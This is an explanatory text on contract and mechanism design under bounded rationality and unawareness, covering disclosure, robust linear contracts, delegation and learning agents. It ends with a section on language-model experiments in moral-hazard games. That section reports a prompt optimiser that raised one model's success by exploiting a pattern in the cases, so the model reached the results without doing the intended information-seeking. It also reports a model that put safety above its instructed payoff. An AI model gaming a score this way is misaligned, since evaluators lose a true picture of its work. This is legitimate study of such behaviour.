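Murooka and Yamashita assume that sellers are rational and some buyers are not. In an experiment reported in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), sellers understood and used deceptive features while buyers seemed naive, even though both were recruited from the same pool. This result makes the assumption seem less arbitrary, given that most people both buy and sell. The paper also cites research on the property market, where neither side is professional, as evidence of a similar pattern in disclosure.

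The difference may arise because a seller knows the item's quality and only has to predict how a buyer will respond to an offer, while a buyer has to imagine what sellers with other items would have done. Participants in the card and voting experiments found this kind of contingent thinking hard.

It is less clear how long buyers stay naive when they see odd offers. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, all existing models of consumer mistakes assume that consumers learn nothing about their own naivety from what firms offer. They find this a plausible starting point but concede that there is little evidence for it, and that a deal may look good enough to make consumers suspicious. In the two-value market, a naive buyer might also wonder why other people pay 1 and turn down 0.75.

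### A principal who hasn't thought of every type

A homeowner planning a renovation may not know everything that affects a builder's costs, so she may fail to imagine some kinds of builder. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, ask whether the builder, as the agent, would tell her, the principal. In their model, the agent can mention additional possible costs before the principal offers a menu. This tells the principal that such costs exist, but doesn't prove what the agent's own cost is.

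In the earlier procurement example, the agent's unit cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The table shows what happens in this example if nobody tells the principal anything.

| Costs the principal has in mind | Contracts offered | Low-cost agent keeps | High-cost agent | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 9 units for 9 | 0 | Refuses | 20.25 |
| Only 2 | 8 units for 16 | 8 | Breaks even | 32 |
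| Both | 9 units for 16, or 7 units for 14 | 7 | Breaks even | 32.5 |

Suppose the principal thinks only of a cost of 1. The high-cost agent can't accept 9 units for 9, so it has nothing to lose by telling her that a cost of 2 exists. The low-cost agent also wants her to know, because she will then pay it a rent of 7 to keep it from taking the contract meant for the high-cost agent. The high-cost agent only breaks even in this example, but Francetich and Schipper set costs slightly below whole numbers and prices at whole numbers, so any agent who gets a contract makes a small profit. Under their assumptions, both types and the principal therefore gain when the agent speaks up.

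Now suppose the principal thinks only of a cost of 2. Neither type of agent tells her that the cost could be lower. The high-cost agent has no reason to, since she would then buy less from high-cost agents. The low-cost agent keeps 8 by staying silent and would keep 7 if she knew about both costs and still thought them equally likely. But since a high-cost agent has no reason to mention a lower cost, she could infer that anyone who does has a low cost, offer 9 for 9 units, and leave the agent with nothing.

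The principal is thus more likely to hear that a job may cost more than she thought than to hear that it may cost less. In this example, the mistake that nobody corrects is also the less costly one, at only 0.5. The loss is larger if low-cost agents are common. If they make up 80 per cent of agents, she still earns 32 but could earn 34 if she knew about them.

Experience might not correct the mistake either. A principal who thinks only of a cost of 1 would see agents reject half of her offers, which should puzzle her. But if she thinks only of a cost of 2, agents would always accept, as she expects.

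Francetich and Schipper start with every possible strategy, remove those that are not a best response to any reasonable belief, and repeat with what remains. They don't assume equilibrium because someone who has just learned of a new possibility has no experience of how others behave in that situation. They also assume that learning of a new type doesn't change the relative odds of the types the principal already had in mind, unless the agent's decision to speak up rules one of them out.

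### What changes with more types

If there are three possible costs and the principal has overlooked the highest, all three types tell her about it. With more than three, the types she has overlooked still tell her, because otherwise she would offer them no contract they could accept. But some of the lower-cost types may prefer to say nothing. A principal who hears of a very high cost may conclude that only high-cost agents would have mentioned it, and stop offering a contract designed for a low-cost agent.

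In Francetich and Schipper's example, the agent's cost can take five values, from 0.99 to 4.99, and the principal has overlooked only the highest. An agent with a cost of 0.99 earns 278.98 by staying silent. If this agent speaks up and the principal concludes that the cost is almost certainly 3.99, the agent can earn at most 277.92. The agent would earn more on each unit than the contract for a cost of 3.99 would otherwise have allowed, but would lose the larger contract meant for a cost of 0.99. The example proves that an agent can profit from staying silent, though the gain here is less than half a per cent.

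Adding more types doesn't help a principal who has overlooked only low costs. No agent mentions the overlooked types, and those types all take the contract meant for the lowest-cost type she knows.

A principal may learn more from several agents than from one. Francetich and Schipper describe a procedure by Pram and Schipper in which bidders report their costs and a mediator tells everyone about any possibilities the reports reveal. The bidders then revise their reports, and this continues until nobody has anything to add. In theory, a procurement auction run this way pools everything the bidders know about and leads to an efficient outcome. Extending the result to a principal who wants the most profitable contract rather than the most efficient one remains an open problem.

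### Silence that a buyer can't interpret

In the earlier example of unravelling, five cars were worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers. Buyers treated silence as bad news, so sellers published inspection reports for every car except the worst.

Now suppose buyers have never heard of inspection reports. A buyer who sees no report notices nothing missing and will pay 3, the average value of all five cars. The sellers of the two best cars show their reports, but the sellers of the two worst keep quiet and receive 3. The buyer's price for a car without a report doesn't fall, so the process stops there.

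In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in a general model that information unravels if buyers are aware of everything sellers could disclose, but may not unravel otherwise. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a product rating that the buyer doesn't know exists. If the seller doesn't disclose the rating, the buyer's beliefs don't change, so any seller with a below-average rating prefers not to disclose it.

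An unaware buyer pays the same as a naive one who knows about the reports but doesn't wonder why one is missing. The remedies differ, though. A notice that every seller has an inspection report would be enough for an unaware buyer who reasons well, but it wouldn't help a naive buyer, who already knows this.

### An experiment on unaware buyers

In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested the theory by adding a surprise to a game that participants already knew. The paper's online appendix gives the instructions for sessions in the United States and China.

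For 15 rounds, a seller knew whether an item's quality was 2 or 3 and sent a message to a buyer, who decided how many units to buy. The message had to include the true quality but could be vague, such as "2 or 3". In the sixteenth round, the item also had a feature, either a or b, which changed how much the buyer should buy. These are the best choices in the Chinese sessions:

| Quality and feature | Units the buyer should buy | Buyer's payoff in yuan |
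|---|---|---|
| 2 with a | 1 | 28 |
| 2 with b | 2 | 32 |
| 3 with b | 3 | 36 |
| 3 with a | 4 | 40 |

In the control group, buyers learned about the feature before the seller's message arrived. In the unawareness group, they learned about it from the message or, if the seller didn't mention it, after buying. The seller of the worst item, quality 2 with feature a, could therefore say "2" and leave out the feature. A buyer who knew about the feature should suspect the worst and buy one unit, but a buyer who had never heard of it could not suspect it.

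The theory predicts that information will unravel in the control group and not in the unawareness group, and the results were consistent with this. However, Li and Schipper found that the difference arose because some sellers naively mentioned the feature and the buyers who heard about it became confused. The theory assumes that sellers keep quiet on purpose and that a buyer who learns of a new possibility understands it at once.

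The experiment therefore supports the prediction better than it supports the explanation. Only one round could serve as a test, because buyers who learn of a feature can't become unaware of it again, so they had no chance to get used to the new information. The confusion also resembles what happened at the Indian textile firms, where a diagnosis alone often did not change how managers worked.

### Rules for people who reason only a few steps

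Even buyers who know exactly what a seller could disclose may not follow the unravelling argument to its end. In the car example, each step of reasoning lowers the price a buyer will pay for a car without a report. Li and Schipper (2020) point out in *Strategic reasoning in persuasion games* that unravelling takes more steps when there are more quality levels. People in their experiment behaved as if they could reason through a relatively large number of steps.

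Level-k mechanism design is the study of which rules work well for people with such limits. When a principal offers a menu to a single agent, limits on the agent's reasoning about others make no difference, because the agent only has to compare the contracts. They matter when two parties with private information have to predict each other's choices.

Suppose a buyer's value for an item and a seller's cost of giving it up are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the standard equilibrium, they trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 0.25. Level-1 traders expect the other side to name a random price between 0 and 1. The buyer offers two-thirds of the item's value, and the seller asks for 1/3 plus two-thirds of the cost, so they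 trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.5.

| Rule and traders | Average total gain |
|---|---|
| Both name a price, equilibrium | 0.141 |
| Both name a price, level-1 traders | 0.083 |
| Fixed price of 0.5, any traders | 0.125 |

The fixed price of 0.5 works worse than letting traders name prices if they are in equilibrium, but better if they are at level 1, because each side only has to decide whether to accept it. Level-2 traders can make deals that traders in equilibrium miss. For example, if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.6, traders in equilibrium don't agree on a price, but a level-2 buyer offers 0.64 and a level-2 seller asks for 0.62, so they trade.

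A designer who knew the traders' levels could therefore adapt the rules to them. Vincent Crawford found that when the designer doesn't know the levels, a fixed price is generally the best of the rules under which traders report their values and believe honesty is in their interest.

Crawford also points out that the revelation principle can fail for level-k traders. The principle lets a designer replace any set of rules with a question about each party's type. But level-k reasoning starts from a guess about how an unthinking person would behave, and that person may respond differently to a question about their type than to a request for a price, so changing the question can change everyone's behaviour.

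Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano proved a version of the revelation principle for level-k reasoning. They required rules to produce the intended outcome at every level of reasoning, and found that such rules must satisfy incentive constraints only slightly weaker than the standard ones. Limited reasoning therefore gives a designer little extra freedom unless they know how far people reason.

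## When the principal does not know the agent's options

The standard theory assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but agents often know ways of doing the job that the principal doesn't. A principal in this position can choose a contract that works tolerably well whatever the agent can do, restrict the agent to a list of approved actions, or start with rough terms and adjust them by trial and error.

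### A guarantee from sharing revenue

Suppose a company hires a distributor to sell its product in a country it knows little about. The company knows of one method, visiting shops, which brings in 16 on average and costs the distributor 4. The distributor may know other methods, but the company doesn't know what they are or how well they work. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the distributor's pay can't be negative.

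If the company were sure that visiting shops was the only method, it would pay the distributor a quarter of revenue, which just covers the distributor's cost and leaves the company with the whole surplus of 12. But the distributor would then only break even by visiting shops, and would switch to any method that paid slightly more. That method might cost nothing and bring in almost no revenue, so a quarter share guarantees the company nothing.

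Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, looked for the contract with the best guarantee. The guarantee is the principal's average profit in the worst case, over every possible set of actions that includes the known ones. A half share guarantees the company 4:

1. Visiting shops would earn the distributor 8 − 4 = 4, so the distributor will use another method only if it earns at least 4 after costs.
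2. No method has a negative cost, so the distributor's average pay must be at least 4.
3. The company receives as much as the distributor from every sale, so it also gets at least 4.

For a share of α, the same reasoning gives:

guarantee = [(1 − α)/α] × (16α − 4)

| Distributor's share | Company's profit if visiting shops is the only method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
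| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 3.73 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.67 |

The best share is one half. The worst case is then a free method that brings in 8 and earns the distributor 4, the same as visiting shops. Total surplus falls from 12 to 8.

In general, if the known action produces an average of E at a cost of c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)². A principal who knows several actions should base the share on the one with the largest guarantee, even if another has a larger surplus. For example, trade fairs that brought in 25 at a cost of 10 would have a surplus of 15 but a guarantee of only 3.4.

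### Why no other contract guarantees more

A bonus for good results can leave the company with little, although it might seem a cheaper way to motivate the distributor. Suppose visiting shops brings in either 8 or 24, with equal probability, and the company pays 14 for a result of 24 and nothing otherwise. The distributor would earn 7 − 4 = 3 by visiting shops, but would also earn 3 from a free method that brings in 24 with probability 3/14 and otherwise nothing. If the distributor used the free method, the company would keep 10 in three cases out of 14, or 2.14 on average. Changing the size of the bonus hardly raises this average.

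Carroll's proof shows how to replace any such contract with a fixed share that guarantees at least as much:

1. Plot the distributor's pay against revenue. Each method produces some average revenue and average pay, and this pair of averages lies in the region enclosed by joining up all the points on the plot.
2. The distributor will use only methods that pay at least 3 on average. Find the one that is worst for the company. Apart from some trivial cases, it lies on the edge of the region.
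3. Draw a straight line that touches the region at that point and has the whole plot on or below it. Here the line runs from no pay at a revenue of 0 to pay of 14 at a revenue of 24.
4. Use the line as the new contract. It never pays less than the old one, so visiting shops is worth at least as much to the distributor as before. The company's profit now rises in step with the distributor's pay, so its guarantee can't fall.
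5. If the line pays something at zero revenue, subtract that amount from the pay at every level. This doesn't affect the distributor's choice of method, and it saves the company money.

In symbols, the line in step 3 gives numbers κ and λ such that, for every revenue y and pay w(y):

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y)

The old contract's guarantee is κ + λV, where V is what the distributor can earn from the known method. In the example, κ is 0, λ is 5/7 and V is 3, so the guarantee is 2.14. The linear contract pays the distributor 7/12 of revenue, so a result of 8 earns 4.67, whereas the bonus paid nothing for that result. This raises V to 5.33 and the guarantee to 3.81. Lowering the share to one half then raises the guarantee to 4.

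The proof works because all the company knows about a distributor with unknown methods is the minimum the distributor can earn. The company can use that to guarantee a minimum profit for itself only by tying its profit to the distributor's pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom had suspected in 1987 that robustness explained why linear contracts are so popular, but they doubted that a traditional model, in which the principal assigns a probability to everything, could show this.

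### What the guarantee needs

Above all, output must not be negative, or at least the principal must know how low it can go. Suppose fines for careless selling could leave the company with a loss of 9. If the company still pays half of any revenue, and nothing after a loss, the distributor could choose a free gamble that has a one-in-three chance of bringing in 24 and otherwise loses 9. The distributor would still earn 4 on average, but the company would lose 2. The best contract pays a share of everything above the lowest possible result, which here means 40 per cent of revenue plus 3.6. The distributor then gets 3.6 even for selling nothing, and the company's guarantee is zero.

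The agent must also have little to gain from the job apart from the pay. If the distributor could gain up to 5 on top of the pay, through some unknown method of promoting other products at the company's expense, the best share would rise to three-quarters and the guarantee would fall to 1. If that gain could reach 12, no contract would guarantee the company anything. Carroll says his model doesn't suit situations where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

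Limited liability also matters, because without it the company could guarantee itself 12 by selling the distributor the right to keep all the revenue. This is the usual remedy when the agent is risk-neutral.

Carroll's guarantee holds even if the principal doesn't know the agent's options, but only if the two agree on the odds of each result under each option. A distributor who wrongly believed that a free method would bring in 9 would prefer it to visiting shops. If it actually brought in 2, a half share would leave the company with 1 instead of the guaranteed 4.

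### Whether worst-case reasoning is too cautious

Few distributors have a free way to bring in 8, and Carroll calls this an immediate criticism of his basic model. He therefore also considers a principal who knows the minimum cost of each level of output, and finds that a fixed share is still best. For example, if every 8 of revenue costs the distributor at least 1, the best share falls to about 0.46 and the guarantee rises to 5.4.

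A more basic objection is that the company ignores how likely the worst case is. If visiting shops is the distributor's only method, a half share earns the company 8 and a quarter share earns it 12. Suppose each contract's worst case occurs with probability p, and otherwise the distributor visits shops. The quarter share then earns the company 12(1 − p) on average and the half share earns 8 − 4p, so the half share is better only if p is above one half. A company with any idea of how large p is should use it to choose between the contracts.

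Carroll suggests a looser reading, in which people who can't solve the whole problem choose a contract that does reasonably well under many rough descriptions of the problem. He also warns economists against using his result to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows every action, because the best linear contract in those models is generally different from the one in his.

Even a principal who cares only about the worst case can do better than a fixed share. No single set of actions is the worst for every contract, so the principal can hedge by drawing the share at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that this raises the guarantee whenever the best fixed share is above zero. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, then found the best way to draw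 it. If U(α) is what the agent can earn from known actions at a share of α, the highest possible guarantee is the maximum over α of:

U(α) / [−ln(1 − α)]

For the distributor, U(α) is 16α − 4 for any share above a quarter, and drawing the share at random raises the guarantee from 4 to about 6.1. The company draws a share between 0 and 0.62, and half of the draws are below 0.38. The distributor sees the share before choosing a method, so it still works under an ordinary linear contract. Random shares help only if the distributor's methods are already fixed when the company makes the draw. That assumption seems reasonable for methods that already exist, but less so if the distributor can look for new ones after seeing the share.

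### Allowing only what is on a list

A principal who can't use pay as an incentive may instead list the actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, a company's procurement manager buys equipment ranked from 0 (the most basic model) to 1 (the most elaborate). Before each purchase, the manager learns their own ideal model, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The company's ideal is always 0.25 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the purchase and that side's ideal.

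If the company knows every model, it should allow anything up to 0.5. The manager wants to exceed this limit when their ideal is between 0.5 and 1. In those cases, their ideal averages 0.75 and the company's averages 0.5, so the limit is right for the company on average.

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, consider a case where the company has never heard of some models and the manager can decide which to mention. In this example, the manager does best to mention every model except those between 0.29 and 0.71. The company then allows any model up to 0.29, and also the model at 0.71.

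The company would reject 0.71 if it knew about 0.5. Because it knows of no moderate model, it must either set a limit of 0.29, which is too basic for demanding jobs, or allow 0.71, which is too elaborate for many jobs. The manager has picked the range so that the company is just willing to allow 0.71.

| | What the manager may buy | Company's average loss | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
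| Company knows every model | Anything up to 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Manager hides the middle | Anything up to 0.29, or 0.71 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Company chooses without the manager | 0.25 only | 0.083 | 0.146 |

Hiding the middle range cuts the manager's loss by about two-thirds. The company is worse off than if it knew everything, but better off than if it chose without the manager. The hidden range grows with the disagreement between the company and the manager. In this example, it extends above and below the company's ideal limit by about 0.83 times that disagreement.

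The company needs little knowledge to prevent this. If it already knows about the model at 0.5, the manager gains nothing from secrecy and mentions everything. If it knows only about one at 0.6, the hidden range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. A single mid-range quote from another source could therefore help the company considerably.

The company also needs to list the models it permits. If it listed only banned models, the manager would keep quiet about other models and could buy any that the company hadn't thought to ban. A list of permitted models protects the company from models it doesn't know about, but it also rules out any of those that would suit both sides.

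A company that suspects this can add a clause allowing the manager to propose more models once the details of a job are known. Auster and Pavoni give conditions under which the clause always helps the company, provided the manager reveals the same models at the start. But with the clause in place, the manager may hold back some models to propose later. When the manager proposes a model, the company can infer that the manager prefers it to those on the list, but it can't infer anything from the models the manager chose not to propose, because it doesn't know they exist.

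An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2021), applies the argument to financial advisers and predicts that they will tell clients about very safe and very risky investments but not those in between. Auster and Pavoni tested this with reports from about 1,400 Italian investors. Less knowledgeable investors said they had been offered fewer products and perceived those products as more extreme. This fits the theory, but people who know little about finance may also forget some products they were offered or regard ordinary ones as extreme.

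### Finding the terms by trial

A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can learn from the results. Stephan Leitner, Friederike Wall and Patrick Reinwald have studied this with computer simulations based on Holmström's hidden-action model. In Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, the principal pays the agent a share of an outcome that depends on effort and luck. Neither party knows how luck is distributed, and the principal considers only a few of the possible effort levels at a time. Each round goes as follows:

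1. The principal has a target effort in mind and sets the share that should produce it.
2. The agent, who knows all the possible effort levels, chooses the best one given the share and the luck they expect.
3. The agent sees how much luck contributed. The principal sees only the outcome and assumes that the agent made the target effort, so any difference in effort looks like luck.
4. Both update their forecasts of luck by averaging the rounds they can remember, which may be the last one, the last three or all of them.
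5. The principal picks two other effort levels at random, either close to the current target or further away, and keeps whichever of the three looks most profitable.

Leitner and Wall ran each version of the model 700 times for 20 rounds. The table shows the agent's average effort in the last round, as a percentage of the best effort under full information. It covers a principal who is equally likely to search near the current target or far from it, where "near" means a fifth of the range. The rows show how much luck varies, measured by its standard deviation as a percentage of the best outcome.

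| Variation in luck | Remember 1 round | Remember 3 rounds | Remember every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| 45% | 68 | 81 | 92 |
| 65% | 71 | 81 | 90 |

Across all versions, effort ended at between 65 and 97 per cent of the optimum. Memory made more difference than the way the principal searched. The principal never settles on the best contract because, as the target gets close to the best effort, a small error in the forecast of luck can make the target look impossible to achieve. The principal then abandons it and starts again from a random target, which Leitner and Wall call the Sisyphus effect.

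Agents sometimes worked too hard because they themselves misjudged luck. When luck varied most and memory covered only one round, they exceeded the best level of effort in about a fifth of rounds, by an average of roughly 30 per cent. When luck varied least, the excess was no more than about 1.5 per cent.

In a related model, the agent bears nearly all the loss from these mistakes. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, gave the two parties different amounts of memory. Principals paid the agent a larger share when they had longer memories and a smaller share when luck varied more. The agent's utility was about 20 to 60 per cent lower than under the theoretically best contract, while the principal always did nearly as well as under that contract. The agent's own memory made no significant difference. A shorter paper, *Effects of limited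 and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021), compares a memory of three rounds with an unlimited one and also finds that the agent bears all the losses.

Reinwald and colleagues compare the principal's behaviour to opportunism, though they say it may be unintentional. A simpler explanation is that the principal's profit changes little when the agent's share of output is slightly wrong. Suppose effort e produces output worth e and costs a risk-neutral agent e²/2. With a share of α, the agent chooses effort α, the principal earns α(1 − α) and the agent gets α²/2. The principal's best choice of α is one half. At a share of 0.4, the principal loses only 4 per cent, but the agent loses 36 per cent. The principal then has little reason to improve the contract and is unlikely to notice from profits that it is wrong.

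These simulations relax only some of the standard theory's assumptions. The principal still knows the agent's preferences and costs and how effort affects the outcome, and the contract can only be a share of the outcome. The percentages also depend on the search rule the researchers chose, and a principal who experimented more systematically might do better.

### Agents who follow a learning rule

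The agents in these simulations work out their best effort in every round. Computer scientists have studied agents who instead follow a rule for learning from past pay. They judge such rules by regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by taking the same action every time:

regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here uₜ(a) is what the agent would have earned from action a in round t, after costs; aₜ is the action the agent took; and the sums run over all rounds. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever contracts the principal offers. The agent doesn't need to know what the principal wants or what contract will come next.

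A principal can exploit such an agent's predictability. Suppose the distributor can do nothing, make a light effort that brings in 10 at a cost of 1, or make a hard effort that brings in 16 at a cost of 4. In each round the distributor chooses the action that would have earned them the most so far, and the company knows this. If the distributor breaks ties in the company's favour, a fixed share of one half produces hard effort and a profit of 8 per round for the company. A fixed share of one tenth produces light effort and a profit of 9, the most the company can earn with any fixed share.

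Now suppose the company pays half of revenue for 20 rounds and nothing for the next 80. During the first 20 rounds, hard effort earns the distributor 4 per round, a total of 80, and light effort would have earned the same. After the pay stops, the total for light effort falls by only 1 per round, so it takes 80 rounds to reach zero, the total for doing nothing. Ignoring the tie at the start, the distributor chooses light effort in all 80 unpaid rounds. The company earns 20 × 8 + 80 × 10 = 960, or 9.6 per round.

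Guru Guruganesh and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for jobs that either succeed or fail, the best plan against this kind of learner takes the same form, paying a positive share for a while and then nothing. The agent isn't necessarily worse off than under the best fixed contract. In this example the distributor ends up with zero either way, and the company's gain comes from the extra output in the first 20 rounds. But the principal needs to know roughly when the relationship will end. If the company kept paying nothing for another 100 rounds, the distributor would stop working and the company's average would fall to 4.8.

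The distributor's regret in this example is zero, because no single action would have earned more than zero over the 100 rounds. But if they had done nothing each time they chose light effort, they would have earned 80 more. Under a stricter standard, called internal regret, this is a mistake. An agent who meets that standard compares each action with the alternatives on the occasions when they used it, so they would soon stop working for nothing.

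Modibo Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen used a version of this stricter standard in 2020 to design policies for a principal who deals repeatedly with a learning agent. Their principal and agent start without shared beliefs about the odds, and both learn from the record of what has happened. The principal can predict the agent's behaviour without knowing what the agent believes, as long as the agent doesn't keep making a mistake that the record reveals.

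## Language models in hidden-action and hidden-information problems

Unlike the learning agents in the last section, language models do not follow decision rules written by researchers. Researchers describe a game to a model in words, record its choices and compare them with the theory's predictions. If the choices differ from the predictions, the model may have misread the game, as a bounded party would, or it may be pursuing something other than the payoff in its instructions.

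### Paying to protect a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's team problem into a text game for language models. In the team problem, members share the result of their effort, but each bears the burden of their own. In the basic version of the game, two players each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is secretly unsafe, and only the other player can find out which.

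1. Each player either answers an easy question about its own list, which earns 0.35, or pays a query cost of 0.10 to learn which of the other player's options is unsafe.
2. A player who has learned this can post a warning.
3. Each player picks an option from its own list. Picking the best safe option earns 0.15, and if both players do so, each earns another 0.50.

Each player gets 0.55 if both pay for information and use the warnings, and 0.35 if both answer the easy question and pick unsafe options. But a player who pays gives up 0.45 for certain (the query cost plus the lost 0.35) and gains 0.50 only if the other player pays too. A self-interested player should therefore pay only if the other is more than 90 per cent likely to do the same.

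To remove this guesswork, Malenfant replaced the other player with a script that always pays and always heeds warnings. Success was worth 1 to the team as a whole, and the tested player received a share α of it. With a query cost of k, the player's payoffs were:

Pay for information: 0.15 + α − k

Answer the easy question: 0.15 + 0.35

The player should pay when its share of the payoff, α, exceeds 0.35 + k, where k is the query cost. If k is 0.10, this threshold is 0.45. A player with a share of 0.40 then receives a payoff of 0.45 by paying and 0.50 by not paying, although paying would be better for the team.

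Malenfant tested five models at nine query costs and many different shares, with 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each model paid and the average gap between the predicted switching point and the share at which the model paid half the time.

| Model | Paid when it lost by paying | Paid at a tie | Paid when it gained | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
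| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0% | 3% | 99% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70% | 79% | 99.5% | None |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 98% | 100% | 100% | None |

Muse and Fable 5 have no error figure because they paid more than half the time at every share tested, so they never switched.

The three errors are smaller than they look. The nearest shares tested were 0.05 to either side of the switching point, and Malenfant estimated the halfway point by drawing a line between neighbouring results. GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid at a tie, so its estimate is slightly too low, while Nemotron usually didn't, so its estimate is slightly too high. Either choice is rational at a tie, so both models behaved almost exactly like the self-interested agent of the theory.

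Opus did not consistently follow its own payoff, despite its small error. It mostly did so close to the switching point, paying in 15 per cent of cases just below that point, but it paid more often where paying would have cost it more. The error measures only where a model switches, so it does not reflect this behaviour.

### Why Fable 5 paid at a loss

Fable 5 paid in 1,366 of the 1,395 decisions (97.9 per cent) in which paying lowered its payoff. It correctly answered all 1,005 questions that tested whether it could compare the payoffs, so misunderstanding them can't be the reason it paid.

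Each model also had to explain its choice in one line. Fable 5 typically wrote that the easy question paid more, but that it would not "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". When the loss was larger, it described the money as modest or synthetic and still put safety first. This looks like the behaviour of a party for whom protecting the other player from an unsafe choice mattered more than the payoff it was told to maximise.

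However, the explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choices. The instructions asked for a check on "safety or format" in each explanation, which may have drawn attention to safety. The payoffs were also only numbers in a prompt, so a model gives up nothing real by accepting a lower one.

Fable 5 also behaved quite differently in the full game, without the scripted partner. It paid in 27 per cent of cases at a query cost of 0.10 and in 6 per cent at 0.15. Even when information was free, it requested it only 56 per cent of the time, and a warning reached the other player and helped in only 6 per cent of cases. More than half of its play with free information broke the game's format rules, which explains some of these failures. But a player that put the other's safety first should have requested free information far more often. The safety-first aim seems to depend on how the situation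 is presented, perhaps because the scripted version guaranteed that paying would prevent harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol changed in the opposite direction. In the full game, paying can't last between self-interested players at query costs above 0.15, because each would do better to answer the easy question even if the other was sure to pay. Both are still better off if both pay, as long as the cost is below 0.30. Sol paid in 78 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.20, in 70 per cent at 0.30, and almost never at 0.40. Its choices therefore matched the pair's joint interest in the full game and its own interest in the scripted one.

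This kind of cooperation is harder in larger teams. With ten players, a self-interested player gains from paying 0.10 only if each of the others is about 99 per cent likely to pay. Opus paid 90 per cent of the time in pairs and 15 per cent in groups of ten. Sol still paid 96 per cent of the time in groups of ten, but all ten players made the right final choice in only 69 per cent of games, because one failure was enough to spoil the result.

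### Success without the effort

A principal who rewards only results may get them without the effort meant to produce them. When Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its use of queries fell from 51 per cent to almost nothing.

The rewritten instructions relied on the most valuable option on each list always being the unsafe one, so that a player could pick the next best. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Like the misspecified models described earlier, the rule fitted all the available data but failed once the process generating the data changed.

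To remedy this, Malenfant scored the instructions on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances could solve them all. Muse then paid for information every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. To use this method, the principal must be able to construct such cases, and so must already know which shortcut to rule out.

Language models can also take the principal's role. Malenfant cites an experiment by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu in which models chose which kind of contract to offer other models. They preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and when they deliberated more, their behaviour came closer to what the theory predicts.

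### Experts who know what the customer needs

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods, because the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. These services combine hidden information about the problem with hidden action in fixing it.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the consumers in such a market. Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a minor treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

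Each expert posts a price for each treatment, and consumers choose an expert or stay out. Only the expert learns what the problem is, and a consumer who has chosen an expert must accept the treatment and pay. Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

| Rule | What the expert can do | Predicted prices | Consumer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Give either treatment and charge either price | 3 for the major treatment | 2 |
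| Verifiability | Give either treatment, but charge the price for that treatment | 3 for the minor treatment, 7 for the major | 5 |
| Liability | Charge either price, but must solve the problem | 5 for the major treatment | 5 |

With no rule, a self-interested expert always gives the minor treatment and charges for the major one. The minor treatment works half the time, so a customer who buys can expect to gain 5 minus the major treatment's price. Competition pushes that price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the expert a profit.

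Under verifiability, the expert prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup over cost. Prices of 3 and 7 give both treatments a markup of 1, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. A consumer who compares markups can therefore tell which experts to trust. Under liability, experts always charge the higher price, but they solve the consumer's problem.

### Consumers who look only at prices

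Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and expert objective. They gave some experts no objective and told each of the others to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of expert and consumer.

With no rule, experts given no objective charged about 5 and 8, and no consumers came. Only experts who maximised the joint payoff attracted customers, and they did so by charging so little that they lost money on average. When experts were liable, every consumer bought.

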